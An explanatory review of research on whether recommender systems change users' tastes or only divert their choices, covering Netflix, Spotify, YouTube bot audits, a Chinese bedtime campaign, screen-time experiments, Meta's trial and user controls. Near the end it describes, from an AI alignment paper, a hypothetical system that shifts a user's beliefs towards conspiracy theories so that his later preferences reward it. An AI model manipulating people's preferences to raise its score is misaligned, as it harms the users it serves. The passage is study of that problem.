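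The obvious test of whether recommendations change tastes is to stop them, or give everyone the same ones, and see whether people who used to get different recommendations still choose differently. If the recommendations only diverted their choices, the difference should disappear. If it lasts, tastes may have changed, but a viewer may also be halfway through a series, or the software may still be using her viewing history to suggest similar shows. A difference that fades doesn't rule out an effect on tastes either, since two years of recommendations might change a taste that two weeks did not.

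Some people who click on a recommendation would have found the same product without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Someone who needs gloves may well need a hat too, and could have searched for one. Analysts who simply counted such clicks estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity and revenue. To measure what the recommender caused, researchers must estimate what shoppers would have done without it.

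### What Netflix's recommendations add

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) made this kind of estimate for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had roughly 7,000 films and series to choose from. Their model treats each day as one choice, in which a user watches a single title or nothing. A title's appeal has three parts:

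appeal = match with the user's taste + bonus if recommended + chance

The match comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the title, much as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Here the software learns the titles' numbers from what people watch and calculates a user's numbers from her viewing history. The bonus depends on the title and its place on the homepage, but is the same for every user. If v is a title's appeal without the chance part, the probability that she watches it is e^v / (1 + the sum of e^v over all titles), where the 1 represents watching nothing.

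In an invented example with only two titles, a film has a v of −2 and a series has a v of −1. Recommending the film adds a bonus of 1.

| | Film not recommended | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the film | 9% | 21% |
| Watches the series | 24% | 21% |
| Watches nothing | 67% | 58% |

Her taste is the same in both columns, but the film gains 12 percentage points, 3 from the series and 9 from evenings when she would have watched nothing.

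Netflix recommends titles it expects people to like, so it is hard to tell how much of their viewing is due to the recommendation and how much to the title suiting their tastes. But Netflix also varies some recommendations at random to learn from the responses. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore assumed that, among users with the same recorded characteristics and history, any remaining differences in the recommendations they saw were effectively random.

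The researchers checked the model with an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more titles from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of a random subset of other titles. The researchers then measured *diversion ratios*, the percentages of a title's lost viewing that went to each alternative when Netflix showed that title less. In the invented example, if Netflix stopped recommending the film, 27 per cent of its lost viewing would go to the series and 73 per cent would not be replaced. The model's diversion ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the experiment, which is good evidence that the model can predict how people respond to modest changes in their recommendations.

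The researchers then used the model to simulate replacing the whole recommender with a simpler one. Engagement is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. The concentration index is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for most viewing.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
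| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier, also describes users and titles with lists of numbers. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, so a better one might have lost less than 4 per cent. But they think their estimates are probably too low, because people would come to trust poor recommendations less. The simulations also involve much bigger changes than the experiment tested.

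Even with random recommendations, the model predicts that people would keep 84 per cent of their present engagement. They could still search for titles and finish series they had started. The current system also spreads viewing over more titles than the popularity list does, which fits the earlier experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users. But this result is for the whole audience and doesn't show whether any one person watches a wider range.

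Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people so often watch what Netflix recommends to them. They compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts. *Selection*, the chosen users' greater interest in the title even without a recommendation, accounts for 51.3 per cent. *Exposure*, the effect of recommending the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8 per cent. *Targeting*, the extra effect of the recommendation on the chosen users, accounts for 41.9 per cent.

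For a hypothetical title with about these proportions, 1 in 1,000 average users would watch it on a given day without a recommendation, and 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. Among the users Netflix would choose to recommend it to, the figures are 16 in 1,000 without a recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with one.

- Selection: 16 − 1 = 15
- Exposure: 3 − 1 = 2
- Targeting: (30 − 16) − (3 − 1) = 12

Recommending the title to an average user triples its audience, but most of the difference comes from targeting the right people. About half of the difference would exist without any recommendation, as with the shoppers who needed a hat. How much is attributed to exposure and how much to targeting depends partly on the model's form, because the same boost adds more percentage points to a chance of 16 in 1,000 than to a chance of 1 in 1,000.

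Nearly all of these results are about choices. The model lets a user's tastes change with what she watches, so a dating show on Monday can raise its estimate of her interest in dating shows on Tuesday. But the researchers say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in determining whether past viewing changes later choices or people simply have different, lasting tastes. They also make no precise claims about whether users are better off. Since nobody's recommendations stopped, the study can't test whether any change in preferences would persist without them.

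### Podcasts on Spotify

An older experiment at Spotify comes closer to that test. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) covers 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Four of the six authors worked at the company. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed each user ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

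Personalisation increased podcast plays by 28.9 per cent. The researchers estimated that the increase came from more people trying a podcast, and that people who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

The personalised group also listened to a narrower range. The researchers measured each person's range with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's plays in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only one category and about 0.69 for someone who splits their plays equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51 per cent lower in the personalised group, while differences between listeners were 5.96 per cent greater.

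The drop in entropy is weaker evidence than it looks. Personalisation led more people to try podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a drop, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about who would have listened anyway. They also split a podcast's plays between its category labels, so someone who plays only one podcast with two labels scores 0.69 rather than 0. The personalised group may therefore have scored lower because its podcasts had fewer labels, not because it explored fewer subjects. Holtz and colleagues couldn't establish how much this mattered.

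Other experiments differ on whether recommendations increase or reduce variety. According to Holtz and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar found in 2019 that recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it, but reduced variety across the whole population. Both can happen if, for example, four people who each listen to a different podcast all switch to the same two on a recommender's suggestion. Each person then hears two podcasts instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four.

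Plays from other parts of the Spotify app, such as search, also rose by 10.47 per cent, and their entropy fell by 3.31 per cent. Holtz and colleagues suggested that personalised recommendations might therefore affect people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that listeners found podcasts on the shelf and later searched for the next episodes.

The follow-up results favour the simpler explanation, that the experiment mostly diverted choices. The researchers followed both groups for another eleven weeks, during which Spotify removed the shelf and then brought back the personalised version for everyone. The differences in listening and variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The same happened in other parts of the app.

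The limited effect is unsurprising. The ten recommendations never changed during the experiment, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast. Spotify also showed fewer podcasts on the home page in the following months, so even people with a new taste for them had fewer reminders. The result counts against the idea that a brief push permanently changes what people listen to, but it provides little evidence about the effects of years of personalised recommendations.

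### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that people assigned to the campaign stayed up watching more videos.

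The platform randomly assigned a tenth of its users to the campaign, and the researchers analysed 100,000 of them and 100,000 other users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of the reminder clips by a fixed amount for the campaign group. It stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so the boost added at most one clip to a feed of about 400 videos a day. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the campaign group than in the other group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher.

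Only 18.5 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the whole difference came from the 16 per cent whose feeds the boost changed, their late-night use nearly doubled. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, and it is worth replicating.

The effect also outlasted the campaign. The table gives the difference between the groups in weekly averages, which are slightly lower than the daily figures for the campaign week.

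| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

The late-night differences are statistically solid throughout. The differences in total use after the campaign are only just distinguishable from chance.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people less celebrity entertainment than they would have liked. Since these people rarely saw it, they had few chances to reveal their interest, and the platform's low estimate of that interest went uncorrected. The reminder clips happened to reveal the interest. The platform then trained its recommender on these people's responses and began showing them feeds they found harder to stop watching.

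The contents of the feeds support this account. After the campaign, the recommender showed more videos from categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see. For example, over the next eight weeks the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9 per cent relative to its previous level, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. People also became more likely to play recommended videos in nearly every category. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change, so people had probably not just become fonder of the app in general.

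Some details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than gaming. The researchers expected the biggest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also could not fully rule out that the clips made people more willing to watch videos of every kind.

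The effect lasted for weeks, but this doesn't show that people's tastes had changed. After the campaign stopped, the recommender kept running with a revised estimate of what each person would watch. If Luo and colleagues are right, the lasting change was mostly in that estimate, and tastes could have stayed the same. The platform could have tested this by erasing what the recommender had learned about some users during the campaign week. If those users' viewing hours had then fallen to their earlier level, that would have shown that the recommender was sustaining the increase.

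In the campaign, engagement conflicted more clearly with users' goals, since some users presumably wanted to sleep and the platform intended to help them. Among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before, the campaign group's late-night use was slightly lower than the control group's, although this could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much users slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up.

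### Bots that copy real viewers

The reminder study did not settle how long a user's interest continues to affect recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) measured this on YouTube with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They also used the accounts to study whether partisan viewing came from viewers or from YouTube's recommendations.

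They took the viewing histories of real Americans from a panel of desktop users. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three chose according to fixed rules, such as always playing the first recommendation beside the current video. The researchers repeated this with 125 histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels, and scored each video from the politics of its channel. They defined the viewer's own preference as a difference:

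preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If a viewer's videos averaged 0.15 and the bot's averaged 0.05, the preference would be 0.10. On average, bots that only followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people they had copied, especially when those people watched a lot of far-right material. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news. The bots' videos also did not become steadily more extreme over time.

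This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations, at least after the algorithm changed in 2019, lead passive viewers towards ever more extreme politics. It is weaker evidence that the viewers' tastes were their own, because the recommendations may have shaped those tastes before the study began, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment. If YouTube had drawn a man towards far-right channels in 2017 and he now looked for them himself, the formula would count that taste as his own preference. Bots also have no tastes to change, so an audit of this kind can show what YouTube recommends but not how the recommendations affect people.

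To test how long past viewing affects recommendations, bots with far-right histories switched to videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 moderate videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with longer histories, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. To measure whether a taste outlasts the recommendations, researchers must therefore first wait until the old history stops affecting what the software recommends, or erase that history. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently at a normal pace.

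### Who leaves a category, and who follows recommendations

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm's 2023 study of Amazon's book recommendations, examines how hard it is for people to move on from a category they used to like, such as crime novels. It uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019. The measure tracks people's revealed preference for a category through their ratings. When someone's preference falls from above an upper threshold to below a lower one, the measure uses the speed of the change to estimate how much effort it took to leave.

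The measure covers only people whose preferences changed. Someone who wanted to give up crime novels but never managed it has no score, although she is the person a critic of Amazon would worry about most. A slow exit is also ambiguous. Amazon may have kept showing her crime novels, or she may have been losing interest gradually. Ratings alone can't distinguish these, because they don't record what Amazon recommended. (The data also don't say how well each book fits its category, so that has to be estimated too.)

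Studies that compare people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them have a related problem, which is that people choose which group they are in. According to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues found in 2020 that Spotify users listened to a wider range of music when they chose it themselves, and that people whose listening became more varied did so by relying less on the algorithm. The algorithm may have been narrowing their listening, or people who were getting bored with their usual music may have both looked for something new and stopped using the recommendations. The same self-selection complicates studies such as Nguyen and colleagues' *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), which followed users of the film site MovieLens over time.

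### Tests inside a system trained on everyone else

Random assignment removes self-selection, but experiments on a working platform have another bias. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe it from their work at the games platform Roblox. A company usually tries a new recommender on a small share of its users while everyone else keeps using the old one. Because the behaviour of that larger group supplies most of the training data and determines which items become popular, the old system shapes the conditions under which the new one is tested.

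Zheng and Zhao define the bias as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of giving the new system to everyone. Suppose people would spend 60 minutes a day on an app if everyone had the old recommender and 63 if everyone had the new one. In a test on 5 per cent of users, the new group might spend 61 minutes and the old group 60. The measured gain is 1 minute but the real gain would be 3, so the bias is −2 minutes.

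Small tests of a recommender can mislead, partly because creators have little reason to adapt to them. If a video app showed a twentieth of its audience recommendations that favoured thorough cooking lessons, few people would film better lessons for that group. They might if the whole audience got the new system. The company could therefore reject a recommender that would have served aspiring cooks well. A small test could also make a harmful recommender look safer than it is, since creators would not yet have learned to exploit it.

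There is still little evidence for this bias. Zheng and Zhao describe a thumbnail design that made no clear difference in tests but seemed to help after its launch, and ranking changes that did better after launch than before. They give no figures, and anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. The mechanism is plausible, though, and Luo and colleagues recognised something similar in their own experiment. The platform trained its recommender on data from both groups, so the campaign may have slightly changed the control group's feeds too, which would mean they underestimated its effect.

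Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own group, with groups of equal size. This would make the comparison fairer but would be expensive. A cheaper option is to expand the test to half of all users and see whether the effect grows. Either method would better show a company what its recommender does while it is running. To learn whether the recommender had changed anyone's taste, the company would still have to turn it off for some users.

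## What users say they want, and what happens when systems ask

A company could ask users whether its recommendations help them do what they set out to do. Companies mostly rely on clicks and watch time instead, because they have far more of that data. But this data can misrepresent a person's goal even if nothing about the person has changed.

### Why longer visits can be worse visits

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a well-meaning party host whose guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, just as the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

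Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The impulsive side reacts to the current video and, if it likes what it sees, goes straight on to the next. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. It also decides whether to stay, but only when the impulsive side loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's real ones.

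A visit then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate side is still getting something out of the videos, and after each one there is a probability q that it wants another. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive side may keep going, with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the videos. Let v be the average value of a video in the first phase, and W the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time. If she opens the app, then on average:

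videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Each video in the first phase adds v − W to her net benefit, and each video in the second subtracts W. If the total would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1 for the woman learning to cook, and the company tries different selections of videos.

| Selection | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
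|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lessons that stay useful for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Clips that are hard to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Clips that are even harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both the useful lessons and the moreish clips lengthen her average visit from five videos to eight, so the company sees the same increase in either case. The lessons raise her benefit to 8, but the clips lower it to 2 because she now watches three videos that she gets nothing from.

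With the last selection, a visit would run to 14 videos and leave her 4 points worse off than not visiting, so she stays away. As the company makes its clips more moreish, it sees her visits get steadily longer until she abruptly quits. Her visits peak at ten videos, when p is 5/6, and by then her benefit has fallen to zero.

Moreishness can benefit her if the more moreish clips are also more valuable. If v were equal to 2 + 2p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would lengthen her visits to six videos and raise her benefit from 5 to 9. Raising p further to 0.9 would lengthen her visits to 14 videos but bring her benefit back to 5.

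In this model, the user's tastes and goals stay the same, which means that long, unwanted sessions don't prove an app has changed anyone. But the model also assumes that she can predict how much a visit will benefit her, and that her deliberate side is always right about what is good for her. A man who resolves to watch only lectures, then enjoys an evening of comedy, may have been wrong about what he needed.

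### People who pay to be stopped

To measure unwanted use, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. In 2020 they recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. In the first survey, more than half said they used their phones too much. About 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and about 42 per cent wanted no change.

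People can easily say in a survey that they would like to use their phones less, so the researchers also tested whether they would act on it. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Once someone reached a limit, the software blocked the app, and any change to the limit took effect only the next day. In surveys, the researchers encouraged people to choose limits that matched their ideal use, but did not require them to set any. Still, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were happy with how they used their phones.

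The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. These people used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of *habit formation*, in which using the apps today increases the demand for them tomorrow.

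This gives some support to the shaping claim, since past use changed what people did later. But people can habitually open an app without liking what is in it. The experiment changed how much people used the apps, not what the apps recommended, so it can't show how much of the habit came from recommender systems. Some of it must have come from messages and ordinary web browsing.

Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that people saved with the limits, because the model adds the long-run effects of habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

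*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates that this overuse costs about $20 billion a year across the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. People can therefore use an app more than they want to and still be better off with it than without it, like the woman who watched eight videos for a benefit of 2.

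The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads and ran the experiment early in the pandemic, when people were using screens more. They found no sign that the pandemic had made self-control problems much worse, and their estimate rose when they weighted the sample to resemble the national population. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the figures may be different now.

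### Asking about each post

Time limits show that people want to use an app less, but not which posts they would rather not see. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about individual posts. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

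Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political posts people want, but they do not show that users dislike algorithmic feeds in general.

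The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Milli and colleagues suggest that this hostility may explain why users didn't want the political tweets it selected.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

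But the feed became less hostile almost entirely by leaving out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also included fewer tweets from the other side. A company that simply gave people the political posts they asked for might provide a calmer feed that told them less about their opponents. These results may be partly because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half picked by an algorithm that favours engagement. A platform could look further for civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without making the feed more one-sided.

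Other researchers have asked about people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself.

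### What a jury heard about time spent

A company's internal documents can sometimes show what it was trying to increase, which surveys can't. Early in 2026, a Los Angeles jury saw some of Meta's internal documents in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She alleged that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health.

*Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) reports that one document, from 2022, listed "milestones" in which average time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. In another, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that milestones were not goals and that the company now focused on "utility and value". According to *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin,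 2026), he acknowledged that Meta had set time targets in the past but said he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month".

The documents show that people at Meta treated time spent as a measure of success, which supports the claim about the system's objective. They can't show how much weight the ranking formula gave it, since a company may forecast a figure without training its software to increase it.

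WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also asked why people would keep using a service if they felt they weren't having a good experience. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, he would be partly right. Someone who keeps opening the app does benefit from it overall, but they may benefit less than they used to and may wish they had skipped the last three videos of every visit. His argument is weaker for children, who are probably worse than adults at predicting how an app will affect them.

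Kaley told the jury that the apps had led her to abandon hobbies, according to TAG24's *Bombshell verdict reached in YouTube and Meta's social media addiction trial*. This testimony bears more directly on her goals than evidence about how long she used the apps. But she was describing her childhood years later, and nobody can know which hobbies she would have kept without a phone. Meta's lawyer pointed to her turbulent relationship with her mother. YouTube's lawyer said records showed that she spent little more than a minute a day on the features her lawyers called addictive.

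In March the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors were not unanimous. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. In July, KFBK's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies were appealing.

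The jury concluded that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Her lawyers had objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and like counts, so the verdict is weak evidence about recommender systems in particular. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether the apps changed what she wanted or made it harder for her to do what she already wanted.

### What regret can't reveal

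Suppose the woman says on Monday that she wants to learn to cook, then spends Tuesday evening watching contests. That is good evidence that the app served her goal badly, but not that it changed her goal. If anything, it suggests that she still has the goal, because she still mentions it.

If an app has changed a user's goal to watching contests, she will say she wants to watch contests, the app will show them to her, and a survey will count her as satisfied. Surveys of regret therefore tend to miss the people whose goals have changed most. A fall in reported regret could also mean either that the app has got better at serving users' goals or that their goals have moved closer to what it offers.

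What people say they want may also depend partly on what they have seen. In the laboratory, people's ratings moved towards whatever prediction they were shown. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's recommendations may have influenced whom people followed, as in the X feed experiment, and so may also have affected the study's chronological selection. A feed can even give someone the goal they feel bad about neglecting. A man who watches dozens of videos about getting up at five to exercise may tell a survey that he wastes his mornings, although he had no complaint about them before.

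People may also report regret because they have read that phones are addictive and think they ought to feel regret. Those willing to pay for time limits are more likely to be sincere, but their willingness doesn't show where the wish to cut down came from.

### Requests in plain words

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and comment on recommendations in their own words. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, explains that a large language model interprets what users write, and that recommendations can change within the same session. A user could presumably ask for knife lessons and no contests, which tapping could not express as clearly.

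Other apps offer lists of topics. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel lets people add or remove interests and look at sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. The panel reached all American users in December 2025. TikTok has keyword filters and topic controls, but says the topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

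PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that people on Threads, Meta's text-based app, can write a public post asking the algorithm for more or less of a topic, and that the request lasts three days. Meta's examples include asking for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet. Three days is too short for requests that support a longer-term goal, such as learning to cook.

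Tapestry also let readers say what they wanted, and it ran each query exactly as written. Meta instead combines a user's request with the signals it already uses, so she can't easily tell how much the request affects what she sees.

### When later clicks contradict the request

An invented scoring rule shows what can happen when a system treats a request as one more signal:

score = predicted chance of watching − penalty for an unwanted topic

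The app predicts that the woman has a 0.6 chance of watching a contest clip and a 0.4 chance of watching a lesson. She asks for fewer contests, and the app subtracts 0.3 from the score of every contest clip. Contest clips now score 0.3 and lessons 0.4, so lessons come first. But the app still shows her an occasional contest clip, and she taps several. The app raises its prediction for contests to 0.8, so they score 0.5 even after the penalty and return to the top. She never withdrew her request, so she may well think the control is broken.

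Resetting the whole feed has a similar weakness. Trattner notes that after a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next. A user who keeps her old viewing habits may soon have her old feed back.

The app could instead treat her request as a rule and show her no contests, whatever she taps. This would be a mistake if she had changed her mind, or if the software had interpreted "contests" so broadly that it also removed useful lessons from a televised competition. Trattner proposes a sensible compromise in which a request to see less of something stays adjustable, but an explicit pause or removal lasts for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. For example, reading one article about a flood would not end a month-long pause on disaster videos.

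The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues worked in much this way. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who wanted ten more minutes at midnight couldn't grant them to herself. The researchers contrast these limits with the more flexible ones built into phones. If people make requests deliberately but do much of their tapping on impulse, an app that lets taps overrule requests favors their impulses. The experiment limited time and not topics, though, so a lasting ban on contests might work less well. Some people who ask for such a ban may hope to lose their taste for contests, which would be a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

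### European rules on control

EU law already requires some user control. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let people choose between them directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Trattner points out that neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, as well as feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms are meeting their duties to children. In November 2026, the Commission was still preparing its proposal for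 a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation.

### Finding out whether the controls work

Asking users whether they like a control is a poor way to test whether it works. Stray and colleagues distinguish feeling in control from having control. They cite evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make people more satisfied, and that people may not notice even large effects of controls that do work.

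Independent researchers could use bots like those Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran on YouTube. Two accounts would start with the same viewing history, and one would ask for no more contests. Both would then watch the same few contest clips, and the researchers would count how many more each received over the following weeks. This would show whether the request had any effect and whether later viewing weakened it. Trattner suggests similar checks, such as whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Researchers would have to repeat the test from time to time, because the models and signals behind Facebook's recommendations "change frequently", according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

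Even if a control does what it promises, a company may judge its value by engagement. In 2025 Facebook encouraged people to save posts they liked so that it could tailor their recommendations, and said in a post quoted by Tubefilter (2025) that this had "lead to increased watch time globally". Saving a post is more deliberate than lingering on it, so people may well have been better off. But longer viewing can't establish that, because people may watch more either when videos are useful or when they find it hard to stop.

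A control also does nothing for people who never use it. In August 2026, at a separate trial in which American states were suing Meta, a lawyer questioned Mosseri about how few people used an Instagram feature that encourages young users to take breaks. Mosseri objected to the emphasis on those numbers, according to Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Allcott and colleagues think their time limits had more effect because the surveys walked people through setting them. An app could also guide new users by asking what they hope to get out of it, then asking again after a month. They would at least give their first answers before the app had recommended anything.

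## When changing a person's preferences wrongs them

Suppose Lena listens mostly to pop. Her music service starts to mix in a little jazz, then more, and a year later she loves jazz and finds many of her old favourites dull. Suppose also that Tom watches a few short videos over lunch. His video app learns what holds his attention, and a year later he watches for four hours every evening. Most of us would say that the music service benefited Lena, or at least did her no harm, and that the video app wronged Tom, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

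Regret would explain why the change wronged Tom, but suppose he has none, and videos are now what he most wants from an evening. If we judge the changes by what Lena and Tom want now, both are fine, and a company could justify almost any change in its users by satisfying the preferences it had given them. Judging by what they wanted a year ago makes both changes bad, along with nearly every case of someone outgrowing a taste. Khosrowi and Beck criticise the idea that recommender systems are good because people get what they prefer. That idea also leaves open whether past or present preferences count.

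### The same numbers for Lena and Tom

Suppose Lena values a week of pop at 5 and a week of jazz at 2. Her first week of jazz changes her tastes, and from then on she values pop at 3 and jazz at 8. This change is unrealistically fast, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Ten weeks of pop | Ten weeks of jazz |
|---|---|---|
| By her original tastes | 50 | 20 |
| By her later tastes | 30 | 80 |
| By the tastes she has each week | 50 | 74 |

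The same figures could describe Tom, with lunchtime videos in place of pop and whole evenings of videos in place of jazz. Nobody could use these figures alone to approve of what happened to Lena and object to what happened to Tom.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob currently wants the system never to show him any, even if he would later come to believe them. As a believer, he would want to see them all the time. Showing them scores -100 points at the first step and +100 at each later one, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment gets a positive total from the third step on. Most readers will find this influence objectionable, but Carroll and his co-authors point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make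 it seem welcome.

Their model extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. A *reward function* assigns a score to each outcome, and here it represents what a person cares about at a given time. The person's state of mind, written θ (theta), can change along with the situation, s:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

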